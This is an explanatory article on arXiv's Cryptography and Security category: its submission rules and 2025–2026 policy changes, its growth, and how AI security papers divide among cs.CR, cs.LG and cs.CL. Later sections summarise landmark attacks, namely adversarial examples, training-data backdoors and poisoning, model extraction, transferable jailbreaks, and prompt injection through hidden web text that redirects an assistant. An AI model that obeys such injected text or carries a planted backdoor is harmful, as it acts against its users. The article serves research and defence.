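# arXiv's Cryptography and Security category (cs.CR) and its AI security papers

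## What is cs.CR, and how does a paper get into it?

cs.CR, the Cryptography and Security category, is a section of arXiv, a free online server where researchers post preprints: papers made public before, or without, peer review. The category covers computer security as a whole, from encryption schemes to attacks on networks. It also carries much of the research on AI security, the study of attacks on AI systems and of defences against them.

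A few kinds of attack recur throughout this research. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Data poisoning corrupts training data to change how the trained model behaves, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model, or learns its parameters, by querying it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to override those of its user or developer. Papers on these attacks usually state a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, can do and wants.

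The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 on a computer under a desk at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it received about ten papers a month. It now holds more than three million articles in physics, mathematics, computer science and other quantitative fields, and has nearly 30 employees. Cornell University hosted arXiv for 25 years, until it became an independent nonprofit on July 1, 2026, with Cornell and the Simons Foundation as founding members. The move changed little for people who submit and read papers. They are affected far more by the submission rules, which arXiv has tightened five times since October 2025.

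### What the category covers

arXiv's *Computer Science* page gives cs.CR a two-sentence description. The category takes in "all areas of cryptography and security", with three examples: authentication (establishing who someone is), public-key cryptosystems (encryption in which one of the two keys can be public) and proof-carrying code (programs that come with a checkable proof that they are safe to run). The description then points to two classes in the subject scheme of the Association for Computing Machinery, D.4.6 and E.3, which cover security in operating systems and data encryption. It does not mention AI. By contrast, the description of cs.LG, the machine learning category, includes "robustness", which is the property that adversarial examples test. On the official wording alone, then, many AI security papers have at least as good a claim to cs.LG as to cs.CR.

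AI can be the target in a cs.CR paper, as in work on prompt injection or model extraction. It can also be a security tool, as when researchers train a classifier to spot malware or use a language model to look for bugs in software. In a paper on a new digital signature scheme, it is usually neither. "AI security" covers work in which AI is the target, but some papers have AI in both roles. For example, a team may use one language model to write jailbreaks for another. arXiv doesn't label papers by the role AI plays in them, so anyone counting the AI security papers in cs.CR has to sort them by title, abstract or full text.

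Many cryptographers post their preprints to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, run by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, rather than to arXiv. cs.CR therefore holds only some cryptography preprints, and AI papers probably make up a larger share of cs.CR than of all security and cryptography preprints.

### From submission to announcement

A doctoral student who has never posted on arXiv might find that text hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's private email. The student measures how often this works on several assistants and writes a paper about it.

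The student first needs an endorsement, the approval of an established arXiv author in the field. An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the subject area that were posted between three months and five years ago. arXiv expects the endorser to know the student or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject, but not to read it closely or confirm that the results are right. One endorsement is enough, and a thesis supervisor is the obvious person to ask. arXiv suggests that people without a supervisor find related papers, use the link on each abstract page to see which authors can endorse, and write to one of them.

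The student next chooses a primary category, the one arXiv category to which the paper belongs. cs.CR suits a paper about an attack. But this attack works through language, which cs.CL (Computation and Language) covers, and it targets a machine learning system, which cs.LG covers. The student picks cs.CR and adds cs.CL as a cross-list, a second category in which the paper appears, so that subscribers to the cs.CL mailing see it too.

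The submission now goes through moderation, arXiv's check that a paper is suitable and correctly classified. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv runs an algorithm to find suspected AI-written papers, and a quality-assurance tool or a human moderator can flag a submission and hold it for review. The moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. They can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, contains plagiarism or falsified data, or is not substantive research, such as a course project or a research proposal. They can also reclassify a paper, so the student's might end up with cs.CL as its primary category or lose its cross-list. An author can appeal either decision but gets no feedback with it.

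Endorsement and moderation are not peer review. Nobody reruns the student's attack or checks the reported success rate, so a serious experimental error could get through even if the endorser and moderators did their jobs properly.

arXiv makes papers public on five evenings a week, Sunday to Thursday. If nothing holds it up, a paper submitted between 14:00 on Monday and 14:00 on Tuesday, US Eastern time, appears at 20:00 on Tuesday. The paper gets its identifier only then, and *Availability of submissions*, arXiv's page on its schedule, warns that the number cannot be back-dated. If the student submits a paper in late September and moderators hold it into October, it will have an October number, which can mislead anyone who counts papers by month.

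Once the paper is out, it is part of the permanent record. The student can post corrected versions, and arXiv can mark the paper as withdrawn if it breaks the rules, but arXiv considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

That permanence matters when security researchers decide how much of a working attack to print. arXiv's moderation policy has no rule on hazardous security content, such as exploit code or lists of effective jailbreaks, and it does not require authors to warn an affected company before they post. arXiv reserves the right to decline any submission, so a moderator could in principle refuse a paper as too dangerous. In practice, authors decide what to include, subject to any requirements from their employer or target conference.

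### How long it takes

In July 2026, a submitter whose paper was on hold tried to find out how long arXiv usually takes to announce a paper. arXiv shows each paper's submission date but makes the announcement date hard to find. The submitter recovered announcement dates from Internet Archive copies of arXiv's listing pages, sampled about every three months from January 2015 to April 2026, and from arXiv's own listings for the most recent 90 days. The submitter then sorted the resulting 63,847 papers by primary category and counted the working days between submission and announcement.

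| Primary category | Papers | Median (working days) | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.CR (Cryptography and Security) | 193 | 1 | 1.91 | 2 |
| cs.LG (Machine Learning) | 803 | 1 | 1.73 | 2 |
| cs.CL (Computation and Language) | 481 | 1 | 2.31 | 2 |
| cs.AI (Artificial Intelligence) | 7,290 | 1 | 2.02 | 2 |
| cs.CY (Computers and Society) | 1,764 | 2 | 6.04 | 21 |

The typical cs.CR paper appeared after one working day, and about nine in ten appeared within two. The mean wait is nearly double the median because a few papers waited much longer. Waits in cs.CR, cs.LG and cs.CL are similar enough that speed is no reason to choose one over another. cs.CY, where a paper on regulating AI security might go, is considerably slower.

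The sample includes only papers that arXiv eventually announced, so it omits rejected papers and any that were still on hold. The 193 papers, spread over eleven years, are also too few to show whether cs.CR in particular slowed down in 2026. For all categories combined, the analysis found no sustained rise in delays.

### Five new rules in a year

The first change came on October 31, 2025, when arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles and position papers in computer science must be "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer review" before authors submit them. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are exempt. arXiv told 404 Media and other outlets that it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that language models had made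 such papers easy to produce. The Decoder explained that arXiv had never officially accepted review articles or position papers, but moderators had let them in at their discretion.

This rule affects security researchers more than most, because surveys have a recognised place in their field. Leading security conferences publish "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organise and assess what is known about a topic, such as all published defences against prompt injection. These papers can still go on arXiv after a conference has accepted them, but by then they may be many months old, and in AI security the attacks they cover may have been superseded. A paper that also reruns the attacks under common conditions has a better case for being treated as original research, though the moderator decides. Policy arguments are harder to get onto arXiv. An essay on whether AI companies should have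 to disclose vulnerabilities, for example, is a position paper, and few peer-reviewed venues in computer science take those. Workshops are better suited to them, but the rule mentions only journals and conferences.

arXiv published no figures to support the rule. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, supplied some, using two methods for detecting AI-generated text. Such text had increased in all kinds of paper and was more common in reviews, as arXiv had said. But reviews are a small part of what arXiv receives, and Antoniak estimated that there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers among the non-reviews. The effects were also uneven: cs.CY could face cuts of 50%. If the aim was to keep AI-written text off the server, this was a weak instrument. It makes more sense as a way to save labour, since a moderator can recognise a survey far faster than judge whether it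 is any good.

Critics proposed gentler ways to save that labour. The forum post *Pre-prints without peer review*, by root, collected replies to Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who chaired arXiv's computer science section. Davide Venturelli suggested a separate subcategory for unreviewed surveys and position papers. Laurence Aitchison wondered whether the problem was that Google Scholar counts citations from arXiv papers, and suggested a "pending" status. Authors would have less reason to mass-produce papers that earned them no citations. Neither proposal would save moderators the work of screening unless arXiv also lowered its standards for the new tier. Another critic, posting as Manuel, thought that acceptance at a workshop should be enough, which would let in more policy essays and leave the first screening to the workshops. The Stanford Digital Repository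 invited Stanford authors shut out by the rule to post there and get a permanent identifier at once.

arXiv tightened its endorsement rules on January 21, 2026. Before then, first-time submitters needed only an email address at a reputable academic or research institution. That address is no longer enough by itself, and newcomers need an endorsement from an established author in their field. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a growing number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

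A student with a supervisor can usually meet this requirement by sending an email. It is harder for independent researchers, who may know nobody who posts on arXiv. They are common in security, where people look for flaws as a hobby, for bounties or as consultants. In *Open Letter* (2026), one independent researcher described asking arXiv for a disability accommodation and being told "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposed a provisional route in which arXiv would review papers from people without an endorser. That would be fairer to outsiders, but it would give moderators more work when arXiv was trying to reduce it.

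In February 2026, arXiv also began requiring an English version of every paper. It accepts automated translations "as long as their content is faithful to the original paper", according to Slator, a translation industry news site. The rule angered some mathematicians, whose field still has a tradition of publishing in French, and a blogger at idrissi.eu called it a soft ban on non-English publishing. Few security researchers will notice the change because they already publish overwhelmingly in English.

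In May 2026 Dietterich announced a penalty for authors who submit AI output without reading it. It applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation", in the wording techyes reproduced. Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist, a chatbot's stray remarks to its user, or a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The author is banned from arXiv for a year and afterwards may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. A moderator has to document the problem and a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later gave CERN Courier a milder account, saying that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work after the ban only in some cases and typically lifts the condition after three such papers.

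arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so one person's unchecked bibliography can cost a whole team a year. AI security authors also run a risk of their own. A paper on jailbreaks prints what models wrote, and a quoted chatbot reply can look just like a leftover one. An automated filter might well confuse the two. A moderator who reads the passage should not, and for these authors the requirement of human confirmation is an important safeguard.

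Others doubted that the penalty would change much. A critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) questioned whether arXiv's staff could apply it at scale. The Next Web pointed out that it catches only careless authors, and that a fluent paper with invented data and real references would pass. This gap is wide in security, where readers often cannot check a reported success rate without rebuilding the experiment.

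### The monthly cap

The most recent rule, in effect since October 1, 2026, limits each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month, in any category. Submitters may also have no more than three active submissions at once, a limit that dates from 2024, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. 闻乐 also notes that a rejected paper still counts toward the monthly limit. Revised versions of existing papers fall under a separate, looser limit.

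Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave arXiv's reasons for the cap. There used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went far beyond it, but AI tools have removed that limit. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and only two more to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

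Dietterich, by now chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, argued from fairness in a statement to Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media. Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. The July analysis of delays found no slowdown across arXiv as a whole. Both accounts can be true if only a minority of papers are delayed, because a median of one day would not change even if a tenth of all papers waited for weeks. CERN Courier also reported that submissions held for review had risen faster than the rejection rate, which is consistent with this explanation.

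Avasthi (2026) attacked the reasoning behind the cap, arguing that researchers who work with AI agents can now get from a question to a result in days, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. In Avasthi's view, the cap ties the amount of science entering the record each month to the hours arXiv's volunteers can spare. Avasthi granted that the load on moderators was a hard problem. The disagreement is partly about what a third paper in a month usually is. Readers lose little to the cap if that paper is normally padding or one slice of a study split into several papers, but a great deal if AI has made careful researchers three times as productive. Such a gain is plausible in AI security, where much of the experimental work consists of running software against software.

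The cap restricts a group less if several of its members can submit, because it applies to the person who submits and not to every author. Large collaborations can therefore get round it by taking turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected. A security laboratory with ten members who can submit could still post twenty papers a month. A lone researcher who finds four unrelated flaws in four AI products has to combine the findings or wait. Waiting risks losing credit for a discovery, because several teams often find the same attack within weeks of each other and the date on arXiv helps to settle who was first.

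arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September. One month's total is a poor test of the policy, though, because the cap restrains only the heaviest submitters, and their submissions could fall while everyone else's rose.

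## How fast has cs.CR grown, and how much of it is about AI?

cs.CR had about ten times as many entries in January 2026 as in January 2016. Around a third of its papers involved AI in the early 2020s and more than half do now. Nearly all of that shift comes from research on attacking and defending AI systems.

### What a monthly total includes

arXiv publishes a list of cs.CR papers for every month, titled *Cryptography and Security*, with a total at the top. The total combines primary papers with cross-lists. *Cryptography and Security* (2024) for May 2024 has 602 entries, made up of 430 primary papers and 172 cross-lists. Anyone who took 602 as the category's own output would overstate it by 40%.

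arXiv has since redesigned these lists, but the totals still mean the same thing. The redesigned list for May 2024 also has 602 entries. The list for May 2025, as it stood at the very start of that month, had 15 entries, of which ten were primary papers and five were cross-lists. Old and new totals are therefore comparable, as long as the month is over. Even then they can differ slightly: another copy of the May 2024 list has 601 entries instead of 602.

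| Month | Entries in cs.CR, including cross-lists |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | 63 |
| October 2020 | 347 |
| July 2022 | 337 |
| February 2023 | 370 |
| April 2024 | 556 |
| May 2024 | 602 |
| October 2024 | 642 |
| February 2025 | 622 |
| April 2025 | 627 |
| November 2025 | 595 |
| January 2026 | 657 |

Conference deadlines raise the number of papers in some months, so it is fairest to compare the same month in different years. From January 2016 to January 2026, the monthly total grew by an average of 26% a year. It grew by 17% a year between October 2020 and October 2024, by 30% a year between February 2023 and February 2025, and by 13% between April 2024 and April 2025.

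These rates differ so much because growth came in bursts. The monthly total rose more than fivefold between January 2016 and October 2020, then barely changed for over two years. It rose by half from February 2023 to April 2024. Since May 2024, every monthly total in the table has been between 595 and 657.

The full-year list for 2025 has 7,924 entries, or about 660 a month. The three months of 2025 in the table average only 615, so the other nine must have averaged about 676, unless one of the monthly totals is incomplete. If cross-lists still make up the same share as in May 2024, about 470 of the 660 are primary papers. arXiv's Computer Science list for December 2025 has 12,036 entries, about 18 times as many as cs.CR has in an average month.

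### How many of the papers are about AI

The titles give a fair idea of how many papers are about AI. The count below takes the first 50 entries of a month and sorts them by title alone into four groups:

- AI as target: attacking an AI system or protecting one, which includes preventing the theft of a model and watermarking a model or its output.
- Privacy-preserving machine learning: training or running models while keeping the data private. This includes federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.
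- AI as tool: using AI for some other job, usually a security task.
- Neither: everything else, including titles that do not mention AI or a recognisable machine learning method.

A title that fits several groups goes into the first one that applies. For example, a paper on poisoning a federated learning system goes into the "AI as target" group.

Of the first 50 cs.CR papers in November 2025, 27 involved AI. Twelve had AI as the target, including a defence against prompt injection, a method for planting backdoors in language models and a scheme to stop the theft of model weights. Eight were about privacy-preserving machine learning, and seven used AI as a tool. The other 23 covered topics such as a Linux network driver, blockchain privacy and post-quantum certificates.

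| First 50 papers of | AI as target | Privacy-preserving ML | AI as tool | Neither | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 34 | 16 |
| July 2022 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 31 | 19 |
| February 2023 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 13 |
| May 2024 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 33 | 17 |
| October 2024 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 28 |
| January 2025 | 13 | 2 | 13 | 22 | 28 |
| February 2025 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 30 |
| April 2025 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 24 | 26 |
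| November 2025 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 23 | 27 |
| January 2026 | 14 | 1 | 11 | 24 | 26 |

Some of these papers could have been classified differently. *Scam Shield*, from November 2025, uses language models to detect scams, but it counts as AI as target because its title also mentions adversarial attacks on them. *Federated Cyber Defense* counts as privacy-preserving because it uses federated learning, although its task, detecting ransomware, is a security task. A paper on watermarking diffusion language models counts as AI as target, although a watermark may serve only to identify machine-written text.

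Classifying papers by title also misses some AI papers. Four of the 23 "neither" papers from November 2025 also appear in cs.AI, cs.LG or cs.CL. One is about generating synthetic data for malware detection, and another is about gaps in intrusion detection datasets. Including all four would raise the AI count from 27 to 31.

### How far to trust a count of 50

The 50 papers are the first of the month, usually from its first few days, and papers submitted together are often alike. In October 2024, for example, Daiki Chiba and colleagues posted three papers in a row on internet domain names. Even if the sample were random, a result of 27 would be consistent with a true AI share anywhere from about 40% to 68%.

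In May 2024, the choice of which 50 papers to count made a large difference. Of the first 50 papers that month, 17 involved AI, compared with 26 of the next 50. Among the last 26 primary papers of the month, 14 involved AI and 11 had it as the target. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had its submission deadline on May 22 that year, and authors often post a paper soon after submitting it. The first days of May therefore gave too low a figure. Early October may give too high a figure because it follows the deadline for ICLR, another main machine learning conference. Three of the first 50 papers in October 2024 have a note saying that ICLR accepted them.

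Combining months reduces this problem. In the three months before 2024, 32% of the papers involved AI and 7% had AI as the target. In the six months from October 2024 on, those shares were 55% and 29%. The share on privacy-preserving machine learning stayed at 8% or 9%, and the share using AI as a tool rose only from 15% to 18%. Security researchers were already using machine learning to detect malware and intrusions in 2020, but many more of them now study AI as something to attack or protect.

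At the recent rate, cs.CR receives roughly 140 new papers a month in which AI is the target. None of the counts in this section include cross-listed papers, which arXiv places after the primary ones.

The April 2025 to January 2026 counts are slightly lower than those from October 2024 to February 2025. The difference is well within the margin of error, so AI's share may have levelled off at a little over half, or it may be slowly rising or falling.

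### Why the category has grown

cs.CR may have grown because researchers are doing more security research, posting more of it as preprints, cross-listing papers more widely, or writing more papers with the help of AI.

Wider cross-listing can explain only a small part of the growth. If the January 2016 list had no cross-lists, and January 2026 had the same proportion as May 2024, primary papers would still have risen from 63 to about 470. That is more than sevenfold, compared with tenfold for the full list. Any cross-lists in 2016 would make the growth in primary papers larger.

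arXiv's identifiers offer another check. arXiv numbers new papers consecutively across all subjects and starts again each month. In January 2016, the 25th primary paper in cs.CR had the number 4263, so the category supplied about 6 of every 1,000 new papers on the site. The rate was about 10 per 1,000 in early October 2020 and 20 per 1,000 over the whole of May 2024. Cross-lists do not affect this measure. It also shows that cs.CR has grown much faster than arXiv as a whole, so a general rise in the use of arXiv is not enough to explain the growth either.

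AI research accounts for most of the growth since 2020. Applying the AI shares from the first 50 papers to each month's total gives a rough estimate of how many entries involved AI:

| | AI entries | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 111 | 236 |
| October 2024 | 360 | 282 |
| February 2023 | 96 | 274 |
| February 2025 | 373 | 249 |

AI entries more than tripled in both comparisons, while the rest of the category stayed at around 250 a month. These estimates assume that cross-lists have the same mix of topics as primary papers, and each figure could easily be off by several dozen. But the two comparisons agree, and the difference in growth between AI and everything else is too large to be explained by sampling error.

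Papers outside AI hardly increased, which is also some evidence against AI-assisted writing as the main cause of the growth, at least up to early 2025. A writing assistant should help someone with a paper on blockchains or network protocols about as much as someone with a paper on jailbreaks. The jump in 2023 and 2024 followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which fits the AI-writing explanation, but ChatGPT also gave security researchers a widely used new system to attack. The evidence is weaker if the people who rely most on AI to write also prefer AI as a subject, which is quite possible. Testing that would require running a text analysis such as Antoniak's separately for each topic within cs.CR.

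These trends may have changed during 2026, but the table ends in January, so it doesn't show how much cs.CR contributed to arXiv's record submissions that autumn. In the neighbouring field of cryptography, the number of papers on the Cryptology ePrint Archive rose by at least 14%. *All papers in 2025* (2025) lists 2,337 papers, and *All papers in 2026* (2026) already listed 2,668 before the year was over. Interest in attacking AI is unlikely to explain much of that increase, because the archive is devoted to cryptography. AI assistance might, but so might a larger field or researchers posting more of their work.

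Listing totals don distinguish growth in research from growth in posting, because an old paper uploaded for the first time counts the same as a new result. George Weir and Andreas Aßmuth's paper on monitoring cloud services appeared at a conference in 2017 but counts toward May 2024, as do papers from the conference's 2021 and 2023 editions. The totals also include student work, such as a bachelor's project and a doctoral dissertation among the first 50 papers of November 2025. Withdrawn papers stay in the count too, including a February 2025 paper on ransomware detection that arXiv withdrew over "disputed and unverifiable authorship".

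To separate growth in research from a change in posting habits, one would have to check what share of the papers accepted by the main security conferences each year were on arXiv. If that share had risen sharply while the number of accepted papers stayed level, posting habits would be the better explanation. For AI security, more research is probably the larger factor. Prompt injection and chatbot jailbreaking were barely studied in 2020, so few papers on them were being written without being posted to arXiv.

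## Which AI security papers are in cs.CR, and which are in cs.LG or cs.CL?

AI security papers appear in all three categories, and their authors follow no consistent rule when choosing one. Of the papers on jailbreaks, backdoors and data poisoning in the cs.CR list for May 2024, most had cs.CR as their primary category. Papers on adversarial examples more often had cs.LG or computer vision as their primary category. Someone who read only cs.LG that month would have missed about half of these papers.

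### Overlapping descriptions

arXiv's descriptions of the categories overlap because they divide research in different ways. cs.CR takes in anything about security. cs.LG covers all machine learning research, robustness included. cs.CL covers natural language processing. A paper on jailbreaks is about security, about the robustness of a trained model and about language, so it fits all three.

The details of the category descriptions settle few cases. The cs.LG description also includes applications of machine learning, so even a paper on a malware classifier could go there. The cs.CL description excludes work on programming languages and other artificial languages unless it also addresses natural language, which might rule out a paper on attacking a code-completion tool.

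cs.AI, the general artificial intelligence category, officially leaves machine learning and language to their own categories. On that wording, an attack on a language model doesn't belong there, but authors put such papers there all the time. The first 50 cs.CR papers of January 2025 and of November 2025 include 25 with AI as the target. Of those 25, 18 also appeared in cs.AI, six in cs.LG and only two in cs.CL, although most were about language models. Many authors seem to treat cs.AI as a general label for anything involving AI.

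### Where the cross-lists come from

This table covers 171 of the 172 papers that authors cross-listed to cs.CR from other primary categories in May 2024:

| Primary category | Papers cross-listed to cs.CR |
|---|---|
| cs.LG (Machine Learning) | 75 |
| cs.CV (Computer Vision) | 16 |
| quant-ph (Quantum Physics) | 12 |
| cs.CL (Computation and Language) | 9 |
| cs.DC (Distributed Computing) | 8 |
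| cs.SE (Software Engineering) | 7 |
| cs.IT (Information Theory) | 6 |
| cs.NI (Networking) | 6 |
| cs.AI (Artificial Intelligence) | 4 |
| All others | 28 |

cs.LG supplied 44% of the cross-lists and cs.CL only 5%. Not all of the cs.LG papers are about attacks: around 30 of the 75 have titles about private or federated learning.

Title words give a better idea of where the attack papers are. The next table sorts all May 2024 cs.CR papers, including cross-lists, whose titles contain one of four words or a variant. One title contains both "backdoor" and "adversarial" and counts only as a backdoor paper.

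| Word in title | Primary in cs.CR | Primary in cs.LG | Primary in cs.CL | Primary elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Backdoor or poison | 22 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Adversarial | 9 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

These counts leave out attack papers that were not cross-listed to cs.CR, so the true shares of cs.LG and cs.CL are higher.

Some very similar papers are in different categories. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples through Unlearning and Relearning* is in cs.CR, while *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* is in cs.LG. *Lockpicking LLMs*, which presents a jailbreak that manipulates a model's token probabilities, is in cs.CR, and *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* is in cs.LG. For image generators, *ART: Automatic Red-teaming for Text-to-Image Models* is in cs.CR and *Automatic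 Jailbreaking of the Text-to-Image Generative AI Systems* is in cs.AI.

### Five kinds of attack

The landmark papers on the five main kinds of attack assume very different attackers, but all except the jailbreak paper have cs.CR as their primary category.

| Attack | What the attacker has in the landmark paper | Primary category |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Full access to the model | cs.CR |
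| Backdoors | Control of the training | cs.CR |
| Model extraction | Queries only | cs.CR |
| Jailbreaks | Queries, plus full access to other, open models | cs.CL |
| Prompt injection | Control of some text the model will read | cs.CR |

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an input *x*, picks a wrong label *t*, and looks for an input *x′* that is close to *x* but is labeled *t* by the model. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured closeness in three ways: the number of pixels changed (L₀), the straight-line distance between the two images (L₂), and the largest change to any one value (L∞). They assumed the attacker knew the model's design and all its parameters. They considered this realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and often use the resulting adversarial examples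 against the original.

Carlini and Wagner attacked defensive distillation, a method of retraining a network that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried. In one extreme case, they fooled an image classifier by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value, a change too small to see. The result also exposed a problem with how researchers tested defences. A successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness, but a failed one may only mean the attack was weak.

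Two papers with cs.CR as their primary category show that researchers still run into this problem. Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, posted in May 2024, broke a defence called Sabre after fixing one line of its code. *Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50*, from January 2025, used the fast gradient sign method, which Carlini and Wagner had described in 2016 as designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change to an input. A model that withstands that method may still fail against a stronger one.

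Backdoor attacks happen earlier, during training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a model, or who downloads a trained model and adapts it. The attacker can alter the training in any way but cannot change the model design the user asked for. The user also tests the finished model on data the attacker never sees, so the model has to perform well on inputs without the attacker's trigger.

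Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US traffic signs that reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, too little for the user's check to detect. They then retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Users often adapt downloaded models in this way, and might expect the new training to remove anything hidden in the old model.

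Few attackers will control the whole training process, but anyone can put text on the web, and AI developers train language models on web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier studies often expressed poisoning as a share of the training data. If the number of documents needed stays constant, that share shrinks as models grow, so those studies make attacks on large models look harder than they are. The pattern may not hold for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than any in the experiment.

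In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues studied model extraction against companies that charge customers for each query to a model. According to the abstract, the attacker starts with no knowledge of the model's parameters or training data. They carried out the attack against the online services of BigML and Amazon. They found that harmful extraction was still possible under the obvious defence of returning only the model's answer and not its confidence in that answer.

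Those models were much simpler than today's chatbots, but by 2024 researchers had recovered part of a commercial language model by querying it. Two recent papers on defences are in cs.CR. *HoneypotNet* (January 2025) counters this kind of theft by planting a backdoor, itself a form of attack, in the thief's copy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025) covers the case where someone smuggles out the model's parameters instead of reconstructing them from its answers.

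In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find jailbreak text that gets a model to comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. They ran the search on two versions of Vicuna, an open model, and then tried the text on models whose parameters they could not see. According to the abstract, the text elicited objectionable content from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, as well as from several open models. Keeping a model's parameters secret was therefore not enough to protect it. The idea of attacking one model to fool another came from research on adversarial examples.

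*Auto-RT* (January 2025) and *An Automated Framework for Strategy Discovery, Retrieval, and Evolution in LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (November 2025) later automated the search for whole strategies, not just effective strings of text. Both are primarily in cs.CR, while the paper by Zou and colleagues is primarily in cs.CL, with cross-lists to cs.AI, cs.CR and cs.LG.

In a jailbreak the attacker is usually the model's user, but in prompt injection the user is often the victim. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake and colleagues described an attacker who never talks to the model and only controls something it will read, such as a web page. They showed that such text could redirect Bing's chatbot, but they didn't measure how often the attack would work.

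The problem was still open in November 2025, when *DRIP* proposed a defence that edits the model's internal representations of pieces of text, and *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* presented a test of how well language models resist injection. Both papers were listed primarily in cs.CR and cross-listed only in cs.AI, so a researcher who followed only cs.LG and cs.CL would have missed them.

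### Attackers or models?

Papers in cs.CR may tend to start from an attacker and a system, and those in cs.LG and cs.CL from a property of models. Paper titles containing "robustness" provide a small test of this. In May 2024, five papers with cs.CR as their primary category had the word in their titles. Three were about malware detectors, one about phishing detectors and one about watermarks for language models. Eight papers from other categories also had "robustness" in their titles, and none was about a security product. They covered subjects such as network architecture, speech recognition and the link between robustness and interpretability.

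The paper by Gu and colleagues also fits the expected pattern, since it begins with a customer who cannot trust a supplier. But there are many exceptions. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* and *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* are both in cs.LG, although they have titles that name an attack and a system. *BadActs*, a defence that works on a model's internal activations, is in cs.CR. The jailbreak paper by Zou and colleagues describes an attack on commercial products, yet it is in cs.CL.

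The authors' field is probably a better guide to a paper's category. Of the 75 cs.LG papers that authors cross-listed to cs.CR in May 2024, seven have a note naming ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and none has a note naming a major security conference. Papers on attacks against AI that were due to appear at security conferences, such as *PLeak* and *ACE*, were in cs.CR. Machine learning conferences are less informative, because cs.CR also has papers from ICML and from CVPR, the main computer vision conference. The notes are optional, so this evidence is incomplete, but it suggests that authors often choose the category their colleagues read, whatever the paper's starting point.

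### How to find the papers

The 72 papers in the title count show what readers of each category would have seen in May 2024:

| Categories followed | Jailbreak (12) | Backdoor or poison (37) | Adversarial (23) | All (72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.CR, primary papers only | 9 | 22 | 9 | 40 |
| cs.LG, with cross-lists | 5 | 18 | 14 | 37 |
| cs.CL, with cross-lists | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| cs.LG and cs.CL, with cross-lists | 8 | 22 | 15 | 45 |

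cs.CR with its cross-lists would have supplied all 72, but only because the count started from its list. Nobody can tell from that list how many attack papers never reach cs.CR. A count that started from a month of cs.LG papers would help to answer that.

The best single category to read regularly is cs.CR, including its cross-lists. These come at the end of the monthly list, and a reader who stops before them misses most of the work from machine learning researchers.

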